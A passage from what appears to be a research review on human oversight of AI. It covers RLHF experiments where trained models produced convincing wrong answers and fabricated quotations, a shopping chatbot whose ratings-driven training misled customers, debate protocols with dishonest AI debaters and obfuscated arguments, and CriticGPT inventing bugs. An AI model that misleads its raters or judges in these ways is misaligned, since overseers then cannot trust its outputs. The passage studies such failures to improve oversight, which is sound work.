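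Chandna and colleagues count the problem as gone when accuracy stops falling as the reward rises. This test is narrow, because a model that earns more reward while its accuracy stays at chance may still be getting better at looking right. Only human raters could show whether its wrong answers have become more convincing, and Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the human study. They also did not test a corrected version of the other reward model for questions, although they expect the same faults to have affected it.

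If raters in the corrected run accepted wrong answers at the rates Wen and colleagues measured for the same reward model, they would approve 46.7% of them before training and 70.2% after. Out of 100 answers, that is 24 of the 51 wrong ones before training and 20 of the 28 wrong ones after. Each remaining error would be harder to catch, but slightly fewer would get through. With the full passage, the false positive rate might rise less than this, or not at all.

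Chandna and colleagues criticize the programming part of the experiment less strongly. Training cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. They would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect, but they made only a few exploratory checks.

### Whether the missing text was part of the design

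Chandna and colleagues printed a reply from Wen's team, who stand by their claim that the deception was unintended. The team say they deliberately gave the reward models flaws to simulate flawed supervision, but never prompted the model to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so. They withheld the passage from the reward model because real raters have too little time to check a long article. They add that popular training software commonly cuts long texts, and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid this. They acknowledge that intention is a matter of degree and that people may disagree about what counts as intended.

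Chandna and colleagues object that the paper mentions neither the cut passages nor the missing ones. They also point out that in the earlier research the team cites, judges who could not read the whole story had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations.

The reply is a reasonable defence of studying badly informed raters, who do exist, but it is less convincing as a defence of describing the training as standard. A rater with three minutes and the passage can check some claims, but a reward model without the passage cannot check any, so the training rewarded fabricated quotations that even a hurried rater might have caught. The reply also does not explain why the model being trained had so little of the passage.

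This criticism does not undermine the human results. Raters with the passage in front of them accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers they saw from the trained models, regardless of how the models came to produce them. But the study does not establish whether ordinary RLHF produces such answers. The criticism weakens the result for programs less, but that result rests on ten raters and a reward based on only a pair of easy tests. A better experiment would train a model on ratings from people who had the full material, give the model that material too, and ask new raters to judge its outputs from before and after that training.

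### Asking raters for their reasons

Asking raters to explain their ratings may not expose the bad ones. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether raters would notice if the response they were explaining was not the one they had chosen. Fifty people compared pairs of chatbot responses and then gave reasons for each choice. On a fifth of the trials, the page that asked for reasons showed the response they had rejected, labelled as their choice. They failed to notice 91% of the swaps.

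One participant had chosen a response that linked the name "morning star" to Venus. The next page showed the other response, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate". Participants could no longer see both responses, so forgetting may partly explain such mistakes. Still, a fluent explanation is weak evidence that a rater has checked anything, because people will write one for a response they rejected a moment earlier.

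A developer who watches the reward may also be misled. Wu trained a reward model on preferences after swapping half of the labels at random, so the labels held no information about quality. He then used the model to pick the highest-scoring of up to 64 responses. The winner's score rose with the number of responses, but a reward model trained on the original labels rated the winners no better than responses picked at random.

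### Ratings before and after the outcome

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people. They say this has already happened in deployed products trained on user feedback, but they distinguish users from annotators, whom developers pay to judge outputs. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied the kind of feedback users give. Their shopping chatbot had full product information, so it could have answered honestly, but its customers could not see that information.

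Liang and colleagues trained one version of the chatbot on ratings given straight after the conversation, and another on ratings given after a simulation of how the purchase turned out. Two hundred people then shopped with one version or the other. They rated the chatbot from 1 to 5, found out whether anything they had bought met their requirements, and rated the chatbot again. The utility score was −1 for an unsuitable product and 0 for buying nothing. A suitable product scored up to 1, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable one.

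| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The shoppers' first ratings were almost the same for both versions, although one version left them worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. For that version, the first ratings did not correlate significantly with utility. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) likewise reports that RLHF increased both top satisfaction ratings and misleading language in a shopping test.

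The objection about missing text does not apply to this chatbot, because it could see every product's features. But the ratings used in training came from a language model playing the customer. The 200 shoppers also did not try an untrained version, so their results do not measure how much training on immediate ratings had worsened the chatbot. And they learnt within minutes whether they had bought the right product, much sooner than most people would discover a subtle bug in a program they had approved.

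## How people judge their own work when an AI helps them

People who use AI for their own work decide whether to accept its answers, as overseers do, though they are not appointed to approve a system's output. Experimenters can compare what these people believe about the result with what happened.

### Scores on a law-school test

In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (2025, published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in 2026), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues gave 246 people 20 logic questions from the American law school admission test. Each question appeared beside a GPT-4o chat window, and participants had to send GPT-4o at least one message before answering. They rated their confidence in each answer and, at the end, estimated how many they had got right.

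Participants using GPT-4o averaged 12.98, about 3.5 points more than the 9.45 averaged by 3,543 people who had answered the same questions without AI in an earlier study by Jansen and colleagues. But on average they thought they had scored 16.50, although nobody scored more than 16. GPT-4o alone averaged 13.65, slightly more than the people using it.

In a second study, 245 people worked with the AI and 207 without it. The experimenters promised both groups a small bonus for estimating their scores accurately, in case participants in the first study had not tried to.

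| | With AI, first study | With AI, second study | Without AI, second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 20 | 12.98 | 13.31 | 9.71 |
| Average estimate of own score | 16.50 | 17.13 | 13.62 |
| Overestimate | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| AUC of confidence | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

The three columns together show that people overestimated their scores by nearly four points whether or not they had AI, so the experiment does not show that AI made them worse at judging themselves. Aalto University's press release, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, leaves this out.

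However, the same four-point gap matters more to someone looking for errors. People without AI made about ten errors and thought they had made six, while people with AI made about seven and thought they had made three. The AI removed some errors, but people were unaware of a larger share of the rest.

Participants may have overrated themselves because they overrated the AI. After the first study, they guessed on average that the AI would have scored 17.7 on its own, about four points too high. The answers varied so widely that a few people probably entered impossible numbers, which may have raised this average. Before seeing any questions, participants had predicted a score of 15.96 for themselves, and working through all 20 questions moved their estimate further from the truth.

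Fernandes and colleagues also gave participants who used AI a 31-item questionnaire about how much they knew about it. Those who claimed more technical knowledge overestimated their scores more, with a correlation of 0.21 in the first study and 0.20 in the second. This is a concern for efforts to improve oversight through AI literacy, including those in European law, but the effect is small. In the first study, someone whose self-rated technical knowledge was one standard deviation above average overestimated their score by about 0.8 questions more than the average participant. The questionnaire's two other parts, on critical appraisal and practical use, had weaker correlations with overestimation, most of them not statistically significant.

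The researchers did not test anyone's knowledge of AI. People who rate themselves generously on a questionnaire may also rate themselves generously on a logic test. This tendency could produce the correlation even if learning about AI has no effect on self-assessment. The university's claim that higher literacy "brings more overconfidence" therefore goes beyond the evidence.

### The Dunning-Kruger effect

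In 1999, the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning proposed that people with little skill overrate themselves because doing a task well takes the same skills as recognising when it has gone well. For example, someone who cannot tell a valid argument from an invalid one will choose wrong answers on a logic test and see nothing wrong with them afterwards. Koch (2026) summarises their claim in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, a review of research on AI and self-assessment.

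The usual evidence is a graph that groups people into quarters by score and plots each quarter's average score beside its average self-estimate. People in the lowest quarter overestimate their scores a great deal, while those in the highest quarter estimate accurately or slightly too low.

Critics reply that two ordinary facts can produce the same graph: the better-than-average effect, which is most people's tendency to rate themselves somewhat too high, and regression to the mean. Scores and estimates are only loosely related, so people with extreme scores tend to give less extreme estimates. Suppose everyone follows the same rule, guessing four points too high on average and raising their guess by 0.3 points for each extra point they score. Someone who scores five points below average will overestimate by 7.5 points, and someone who scores five points above average will overestimate by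 only 0.5. The low scorer looks far less self-aware, although both use the same poor rule.

The pattern has reappeared in large samples, including that of Jansen and colleagues. Defenders cite this, but it is a weak reply because a statistical artefact would reappear too. Other evidence answers the objection more directly. Kruger and Dunning taught some participants how to solve the logic problems, and reported that low scorers then judged their earlier performance more accurately. Jansen and colleagues compared a model in which everyone is equally poor at judging their own answers with one in which low scorers are worse at it, and the second fitted their data better. So the dispute is partly about how much of the pattern Kruger and Dunning's explanation accounts for once the statistical effects are removed.

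### What vanished when people used AI

Fernandes and colleagues report that the Dunning-Kruger effect disappeared when people used AI. They base this on a model in which a person with skill level θ is expected to answer a share Φ(θ) of the questions correctly, and estimates that share as Φ((θ + b)/σ). Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a proportion between 0 and 1. A bias b above 0 raises everyone's estimate. A noise term σ above 1 pulls estimates towards the middle, so weak performers overestimate more and strong ones less. The researchers count the effect as present only if b is above 0 and σ is above 1.

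In the first study, b was set at 0.23 and σ at 1.78 for people without AI, based on data from Jansen and colleagues. For people with AI, b was 0.45 and σ was 1.01. Entering these values into the formula gives the following estimates.

| Expected score out of 20 | Estimate without AI | Estimate with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.0 | 8.2 |
| 10 | 11.0 | 13.4 |
| 16 | 14.5 | 18.0 |

Strong performers underestimate their own performance when they work without AI, but everyone overestimates theirs when they work with it. The effect therefore disappeared mostly because the best performers no longer underestimated themselves, not because people with AI judged themselves more accurately.

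The pattern also appeared in the raw scores. Among participants who used AI in the first study, the lowest-scoring group overestimated their scores by 4.5 points and the highest-scoring group by 1.7, although the highest-scoring group got 16 right and so could not have overestimated by more than four. The second study showed a similar difference.

The model also provides little evidence about Kruger and Dunning's explanation, because it gives one value of σ to a whole group and so cannot show whether unskilled people have less insight than skilled ones. A more direct test is whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones less well for low scorers than for high scorers. Among people with AI, the correlation between this separation (AUC) and score was close to zero in both studies (0.03 and 0.09).

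A score earned with AI is a poor measure of a person's own skill. In the first study, 136 of the 246 participants scored 14, 15 or 16, close to what GPT-4o scored alone. Someone who could have solved most of the questions unaided and someone who copied every answer might both have scored 14. An organisation that picks reviewers by how well they perform with AI could also struggle to tell which of them can catch the AI's mistakes.

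### Developers who thought AI had saved them time

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) found a large gap between believed and measured time, even though time is easier to measure than the quality of an answer. The researchers, who work at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years, and paid them $150 an hour.

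The developers listed 246 real tasks from their own projects, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The experimenters then randomly chose the tasks on which the developers could not use generative AI. On the others, the developers could use any AI tools they liked, or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models then available.

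| | Effect of AI on time per task |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before starting | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate after finishing | 20% less |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Forecast by economists | 39% less |
| Measured effect | 19% more |

If a task takes 100 minutes without AI, the developers would believe that AI had cut the time to 80 minutes, when AI had actually increased it to about 119. Their estimate had changed by only four percentage points after weeks of experience.

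The measured times came mostly from the developers' own reports, which the experimenters supplemented with screen recordings, so the developers had themselves recorded most of the data that contradicted their judgment. They could not have seen the slowdown in any single task, because they did each task only once and never learnt how long it would have taken the other way. A developer who finishes a task in two hours with AI can only guess how long it would have taken without AI, and may guess three hours. Even comparing all their own tasks would have told them little, because each developer completed only about 15 and the tasks varied in difficulty.

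### How the speed estimate stands in 2026

The slowdown occurred among developers who knew their projects exceptionally well and used early-2025 tools. Becker and colleagues warned that better models might speed up the same developers. In February, METR (2026) published results from a second experiment, which began in August 2025 and covered more than 800 tasks. The results suggest that this speedup has probably happened.

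| | Developers | Measured effect on time | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Both of the later intervals include no effect. METR also considers the data unreliable, mainly because some developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to risk doing unaided. One avoided any task that he thought AI could finish in two hours but would take him 20. The withheld tasks were probably the ones on which AI saved the most time, so the true speedup is likely larger than the measured one. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged people from taking part. Developers who ran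 several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

Developers may have been better at predicting which tasks AI would speed up than at judging its overall effect. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This is one blogger's analysis of a flawed dataset.

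Larger estimates come from weaker methods. In a survey of 349 technical workers that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Respondents claimed a smaller rise in the value of their work, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on how the question was worded, perhaps because AI had led them to do quick tasks they would otherwise have skipped. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial. Of the seven people who claimed the most extreme gains in value, two had published work that METR could inspect, and METR was confident that both had overstated their gains.

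Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to avoid self-reports by starting from the amount of code Anthropic's staff merge each day, which the company says is eight times what it was in 2021–2024. He inferred that AI coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree, and the calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. Becker and colleagues had avoided counting lines of code because AI can write longer programs that do no more.

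None of this evidence remeasures the gap between developers' beliefs about their productivity and the truth. According to METR, the 2025 trial is the only known study to have collected both self-reports and experimental measurements of the same people's productivity. The estimated gap of 39 percentage points therefore still comes from 16 developers. A later speedup does not show that the gap has closed, because developers can work faster with AI and still overestimate how much faster. The gap could have shrunk, though, if the tools now speed up work as much as developers already believed they did.

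### Using AI for sums

People may also misjudge how much they rely on AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report three studies of short tasks, such as adding 27 and 56, with 2,691 participants in total. One group said whether they would prefer to do each task alone or with an AI model, and chose AI for 33% of tasks. Another group did the tasks with a chatbot available, and used it for 47% of them. On the easier tasks, the figures were 20% and 38%.

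The researchers used separate groups because people who have just stated a preference might feel bound to act on it. The study therefore does not show that any individual misjudged their own use. The first group also said what they would prefer, which is not quite the same as predicting what they would do with a chatbot on the screen.

The error was clearer in the second study. People expected AI to save 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5, and on the easier tasks it added ten seconds. They predicted their time without AI quite well (99 seconds against an actual 93.7), but expected to need 43.3 seconds with AI and needed 86.2. Just writing the prompt took 48.7 seconds. On the law-school test, by contrast, people misjudged their own scores just as much without AI. Most people have much more practice at timing simple tasks than at marking their own logic.

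Trying AI did not correct the error. In the third study, participants who had to do two tasks with AI then chose it for 44.5% of later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had done the first two alone. They were also more likely to think AI would be faster. Like the developers, they had no way to see how long the same task would have taken without it.

### Whether fluent answers hide difficulty

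A common explanation for these errors is that AI removes signals people use to monitor themselves. Someone who changes her mind twice over a logic question has reason to doubt her answer. If a chatbot gives her a fluent answer within seconds, she never struggles with the question and may not notice it was hard. Koch argues that people can't easily tell whether they have understood an explanation or merely read a fluent one, and so judge their own ability by the quality of the AI's output.

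People may misjudge themselves when an AI helps them because they no longer feel how hard the question is, but the evidence for this is indirect. Koch cites an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, in which longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. This shows that wording can raise people's trust in an answer, but not that losing the sense of difficulty makes them misjudge themselves.

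If AI takes away useful signals, confidence should separate right from wrong answers less well with AI than without it. In the law-school experiment, the AUC was 0.62 with AI and 0.61 without. People had poor insight into their answers in both conditions, so AI either took away few signals they were using or gave them others that made up for the loss. Participants' high predictions before the first question also need another explanation, such as AI's reputation or their past experience with it. The economists and machine-learning experts who overestimated the benefit to developers had not done the tasks, so they can hardly have been misled by how easy the work felt.

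Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, suggests in Aalto University's press release that people might judge their own work more accurately if they questioned the AI more, since most participants rarely sent more than one prompt per question. The 246 participants in the first study sent 11,944 prompts, or about 2.4 per question, so a minority must have sent many more. The researchers classed about three quarters of the prompts as copies of the question. But more prompting may not help. Recchia and colleagues reexamined conversations about exam questions and found that those ending in wrong answers were longer on average.

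There is little other research to settle the matter. Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon (2026), in *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition*, found 584 empirical papers, only 21 of them about recent AI. Those 21 relied overwhelmingly on self-reports, which are a poor way to tell whether people misjudge themselves. The review also covered only harmful effects, so it would have missed studies in which AI improved people's self-assessment.

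### From users to overseers

An appointed overseer might do better than these users. Someone whose job is to find faults may look harder than someone who wants to finish a test, and has less reason to feel flattered when the AI's answer is good. The developers' mistake was also about time, so it doesn't show whether they could find bugs. Other programmers typically reviewed their code before it entered the projects, and Becker and colleagues note that accepted code in these projects rarely contained mistakes.

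The weakness of self-reports is more likely to carry over to reviewers. A reviewer who says an AI tool helps her find more errors is guessing how many she would have found without it, much as the developers guessed how long their work would have taken without AI. Her employer could measure the tool's effect on her speed by assigning it at random to some of her cases, as METR did with the developers' tasks. To measure its effect on her accuracy, the employer would also need to know the correct answers.

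## Judges of debates between AI systems

A reviewer who works with one AI assistant has to think of the objections to its answers herself. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having a second AI raise them. Two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards only the winner, so each system has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

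### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Suppose two AI systems, Alice and Bob, disagree about how many prime numbers there are below 64. The right answer is 18, but Alice claims 19. The judge can test whether one number is prime but has no time to test them all. Alice must say how many of her primes are below 32 and how many are 32 or above, and she answers 11 and 8. Bob knows that the upper half contains only 7, so he disputes that half. Alice then splits it in the same way, and they continue until a single number is left, which the judge can test.

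| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 63 | 19 | 18 |
| 32 to 63 | 8 | 7 |
| 48 to 63 | 4 | 3 |
| 56 to 63 | 3 | 2 |
| 60 to 63 | 2 | 1 |
| 62 to 63 | 1 | 0 |
| 63 | 1 | 0 |

Alice now has to defend the claim that 63 is prime, and the judge can see that this is false because 63 is 7 times 9. Apart from that, the judge only had to check that Alice's counts added up. Six splits are enough for 64 numbers, and 30 for about a billion. Irving and colleagues prove that with perfect debaters, a judge who can do only quick calculations could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

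The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question. It also depends on the judge being able to tell a settled dispute from one that only seems settled. In another of their examples, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge could have felt sure after any of these statements. Irving and colleagues therefore want the debate to continue until one side resigns because it does not expect to change the judge's mind, even if the judge already feels sure.

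A debater's resignation is good evidence only if that debater would have found a better reply had there been one. Bob could refute Alice's count because he knew the true count for every range.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates between people, mainly about physics problems. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument that both sides knew was wrong, but neither could find the mistake. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

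One example uses RSA-2048, a number so large that nobody knows how to find its factors, although a quick test shows that it has some. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, and splits this into the claims that there is no factor below some number X and that there is none above it. One of these must be false, but the honest debater does not know which. However often the debaters split the range, they will almost certainly end up with numbers that really are not factors.

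Barnes and Christiano do not expect this trick to work, because the honest debater could explain to the judge that factoring is hard, so failing to find a factor proves little. The physics arguments contained no such clue. A dishonest debater could build a physics argument from supporting claims that would probably be true if the answer were right and would have about an even chance of being true if it were wrong, without knowing which claims were false. Honest arguments could look much the same, since some had around 30 steps when less than half finished.

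Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and the judge thinks it equally likely to be sound or unsound. Neither debater can point to a flaw, so the judge checks 20 steps at random and finds nothing wrong. How much more confident the judge should become depends on how many flaws an unsound argument would contain.

| Flawed steps if the argument is unsound | Chance that 20 checks would find one | Chance that the argument is sound after 20 clean checks |
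|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 50.5% |
| 10 | 18% | 55% |
| 100 | 88% | 89% |

If a single flaw is enough to ruin the argument, the judge has learnt almost nothing, and would need to check about 950 steps to be 95% sure that the argument is sound. But a judge who wrongly believes that the opponent would have found any flaw 80% of the time will be 83% sure after the opponent reports none. People who researched GPT-4's answers may have made a similar mistake by overrating their own searches, though an opponent's search may be harder to assess.

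The honest debater can warn the judge that an obfuscated argument must have a flaw somewhere, but a dishonest debater can give the same warning about a sound argument. If the judge ignores such warnings, obfuscated arguments will win, and if the judge always heeds them, long honest arguments will lose. A judge who understood this would stay close to 50% confidence in either debater and would recognise that they could not check the argument.

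Sometimes the judge would need to make implausibly fine distinctions to side with the honest debater. In one of the physics arguments, the largest disagreement about any single step was whether its probability was roughly 100% or 96%. Barnes and Christiano note that judges often had to be at least 99% confident about a step to favour the honest side.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the honest side can win without finding the flaw. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks one of the smaller claims and bets that the estimate is too high or too low. The two AIs repeat this process on that claim until they reach one that a human can judge. At each stage, the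 prover gains in proportion to the estimator's error if it bet in the right direction, and loses in proportion to that error if it did not.

Suppose the prover needs ten claims to be true, and one of them is false, but neither side can tell which. The estimator can reject the prover's conclusion without naming the flaw by saying that exactly one claim is false, so each is 90% likely to be true. If the prover picks a claim at random and bets that 90% is too low, it gains 10 points nine times in ten and loses 90 points the other time. Because the prover cannot find the flaw either, it gains nothing on average.

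Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover with a suitable argument can expect to win against any estimator. They also prove that for every dishonest prover there is an estimator that can beat it on average without needing far more computing power. Their bound on how much more it needs contains the factor 2³𐞥, where q is the number of claims at each stage, so with ten claims this factor is about a billion.

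For an argument to be suitable, the prover must be able to answer every smaller claim that could come up. The argument must also be stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of those claims cannot greatly change the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of published studies found effective. A sixth of all the studies could turn out to be worthless without reversing the majority. An argument that needs all ten of its claims is less stable, because a 1% chance of error in each could add up to a 10% chance of error in the conclusion. With 1,000 necessary claims, the same 1% could make the conclusion worthless.

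If the prover has only unstable arguments, it will lose even when it is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as erring on the side of safety. But it could be a serious limitation, because Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions have no justification small or robust enough to check in this way.

An earlier version of the paper had a mistake in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. Three of the six authors found and corrected the mistake, and the July 2026 version contains the new proof. The proof treats the human's verdict on the final claim as correct, so it offers no protection against a judge who is confidently wrong about that claim. Only experiments with people can show how often this happens.

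### Debates with human judges

In early trials in 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns about short stories did not significantly improve judges' accuracy.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues had more success with longer debates in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Their judges answered questions about science-fiction stories that they could not read. Two debaters who could read the story argued for different answers, one of them correct, and could show the judge short quotations that the debate website marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions, gave a probability for each answer after every round, and chose when to stop. The 19 participants, most of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. In some sessions GPT-4 argued instead. For comparison, other sessions used consultancy, in which a single adviser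 argued for an answer that was wrong half the time.

| | Judges' accuracy | Calibration error | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 84% | 0.11 | −0.89 |
| One human adviser | 74% | 0.17 | −1.24 |
| Debate between two copies of GPT-4 | 78% | 0.16 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 as the only adviser | 80% | 0.17 | −1.16 |

Judges were significantly more accurate with debate than with consultancy when people did the arguing (p = 0.04). The difference was not significant when GPT-4 argued, probably because it argued badly for wrong answers. Judges chose the wrong answer 40% of the time when their adviser was a dishonest human, compared with 13% when it was a dishonest GPT-4.

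The calibration error is the average gap between judges' confidence and their accuracy when verdicts are grouped by confidence in steps of ten percentage points. A judge's score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each time they chose to continue. Unlike the payments in Wen and colleagues' experiment, this score gives judges no reason to exaggerate their confidence.

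A judge who immediately reported 50% confidence would have scored −1, higher than the average score in every setting except debates between people. The deduction for extra rounds explains part of this, and confident mistakes can explain the rest. For example, a judge who is right 74% of the time would score −0.83 on average by always reporting 74% confidence but −1.18 by always reporting 95%, before any deduction for extra rounds.

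In all four settings, judges were overconfident when they reported confidence between 90% and 100%. Even in debates between people, they were right only 88% of the time when they were at least 95% confident. Below 90%, they tended to be underconfident in debates between people and overconfident with a human adviser.

Some judges ended the debate too soon. In 25% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge decided after one round, before either debater could answer the other. In another 8%, the judge stopped immediately after switching sides. These judges thought the dispute was settled when it was still open. Irving and colleagues' rule of waiting until a debater resigns might have prevented this mistake. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring another round in both situations.

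Judges learnt the correct answer after every session, and participants met regularly to discuss debates that had gone wrong. This feedback may have reduced the judges' overconfidence but did not eliminate it. The calibration figures combine early and late verdicts, and no group judged without feedback, so the experiment cannot show the effect of feedback.

### Better calibrated judges

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used similar questions but had GPT-4-Turbo do all the arguing. It wrote 16 drafts of each argument, and an AI model selected the most persuasive. The researchers trained 30 people as judges and kept the 21 who agreed most with the others and explained their verdicts best. These judges were right 88% of the time in debates and 78% with a single adviser, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question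 and the possible answers.

The judges were underconfident in debates, but better calibrated than with a single adviser. Their confidence also helped to identify their mistakes. In debates where they could not ask questions, they were at least 75% confident in 65% of their verdicts, and 94% of those were right. Their overall accuracy was 88%, which implies that about 77% of the less confident verdicts were right. Out of 100 verdicts, an organisation that rechecked only the 35 less confident ones could find about 8 of the 12 errors, while rechecking 35 at random would find about 4.

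Accuracy in debates also rose, to between 95% and 98%, when Khan and colleagues combined up to six verdicts on the same question and gave more weight to the confident ones. Combining verdicts could help because the average judge was usually right, unlike the students in Epping and colleagues' study when they looked for rare blast cells.

Khan and colleagues' judges received no feedback after their initial training, so people can be well calibrated without feedback on every verdict. This does not show that feedback is useless, because the judges and debaters differed from those in Michael and colleagues' experiment. The confidence scale also stopped at 95%, so judges could not report being almost certain.

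In both experiments, when judges with a single adviser made errors, it was most often because they had failed to get a dishonest adviser to reveal the crucial evidence. Khan and colleagues found this in 74% of such errors. They point out that when an adviser offers no evidence against its own answer, the judge cannot easily tell whether none exists or the adviser is hiding it. In a debate, the opponent can quote the missing passage. Judges still made errors in debates, mostly in part because the honest debater had chosen poor quotations.

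These results depend on debaters having genuine quotations to show the judge. Khan and colleagues warn that without them, a dishonest debater could invent a different story. Michael and colleagues report that obfuscated arguments were not a significant problem in their debates. However, a few quotations from a short story can settle many questions, and long chains of reasoning would be a harder test of a judge's calibration.

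Judges in these experiments also had no strong opinion about the answer beforehand, since they knew nothing of the story. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) instead recruited judges who already held mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy in both groups. Among judges with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after, confidence still rose by 9.9% with debate, compared with 20.0% with consultancy.

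### What the comparison leaves out

Both experiments compared debate with ordinary consultancy. Michael and colleagues chose this baseline as a worst case of what training on human approval might produce. But the comparison does not show whether debate works better than accepting a good AI model's answer.

In a study by Khan and colleagues, people judging debates answered 88% of the questions correctly, while an AI judge that could read the stories answered 92.5% correctly. The people might have been right more often if they had let a model read the story and accepted its answer, but the comparison is rough because their main test covered only 47 questions.

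Debate could be worth using even if it lowered overall accuracy. If a model is right 92.5% of the time, someone who accepts all its answers accepts 7.5 wrong ones per 100. Judges who were right 88% of the time, whether the model's answer was right or wrong, would accept only 0.9 wrong answers per 100 but reject about 11 right ones. They would make more mistakes in total, but debate would still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer did more than about 1.7 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. This calculation probably overstates the benefit of debate, since questions that mislead the model may also mislead the judge.

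To find out, experimenters would have to compare debate with open consultancy, in which the AI argues for the answer it has chosen. Kenton and colleagues made this comparison in 2024 with AI models as judges. According to Recchia and colleagues, open consultancy was difficult to beat reliably in that study too. But AI judges may not be a good guide to human ones. GPT-4-Turbo was consistently overconfident about the same debates in which Khan and colleagues' human judges were underconfident. Swapping the positions of the two answers sometimes made it reverse its verdict while remaining more than 98% confident.

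Recchia and colleagues knew of no published study in which debate beat open consultancy with human judges and a frontier model. Their own preliminary experiment with GPT-3.5 tested only a very simple form of debate, in which neither side could reply to the other. Half of the participants read one AI-written argument for each answer before chatting with the model. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who only chatted and 75% for the model alone. The arguments seem to have brought people roughly up to the model's level, but the lack of replies made this a weak test of debate.

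## Fact-checkers given an AI's help or an AI's confidence

A debate needs two AI systems and a judge willing to follow several rounds of argument. It is simpler to have one AI point out faults and let a person decide which are real. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* describes OpenAI's 2024 trial of this method with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticise code. Contractors planted subtle bugs in programs that ChatGPT had written, so the experimenters knew what there was to find. CriticGPT caught many more of these bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each program.

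CriticGPT's critiques also included nonexistent bugs much more often than people's did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but contained more invented ones. Reviewers who edited CriticGPT's critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT and reported fewer invented bugs, though still more than people working alone.

The critic could also reveal problems that an earlier rater had missed. OpenAI ran it on ChatGPT answers that one rater had called flawless. When the critic flagged a problem, a second rater who saw the critique reviewed the answer, and found a serious problem 24% of the time. Second raters without critiques found one 6% of the time. The comparison is uneven because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged. There was also no ground truth to show how many of the second raters who saw critiques had believed an invented problem.

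### Sending the doubtful cases to people

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind let an AI decide the cases it was confident about and gave people the rest. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini had given to real users, and asked whether each was accurate. They treated the majority verdict of three trained fact-checkers as the correct answer.

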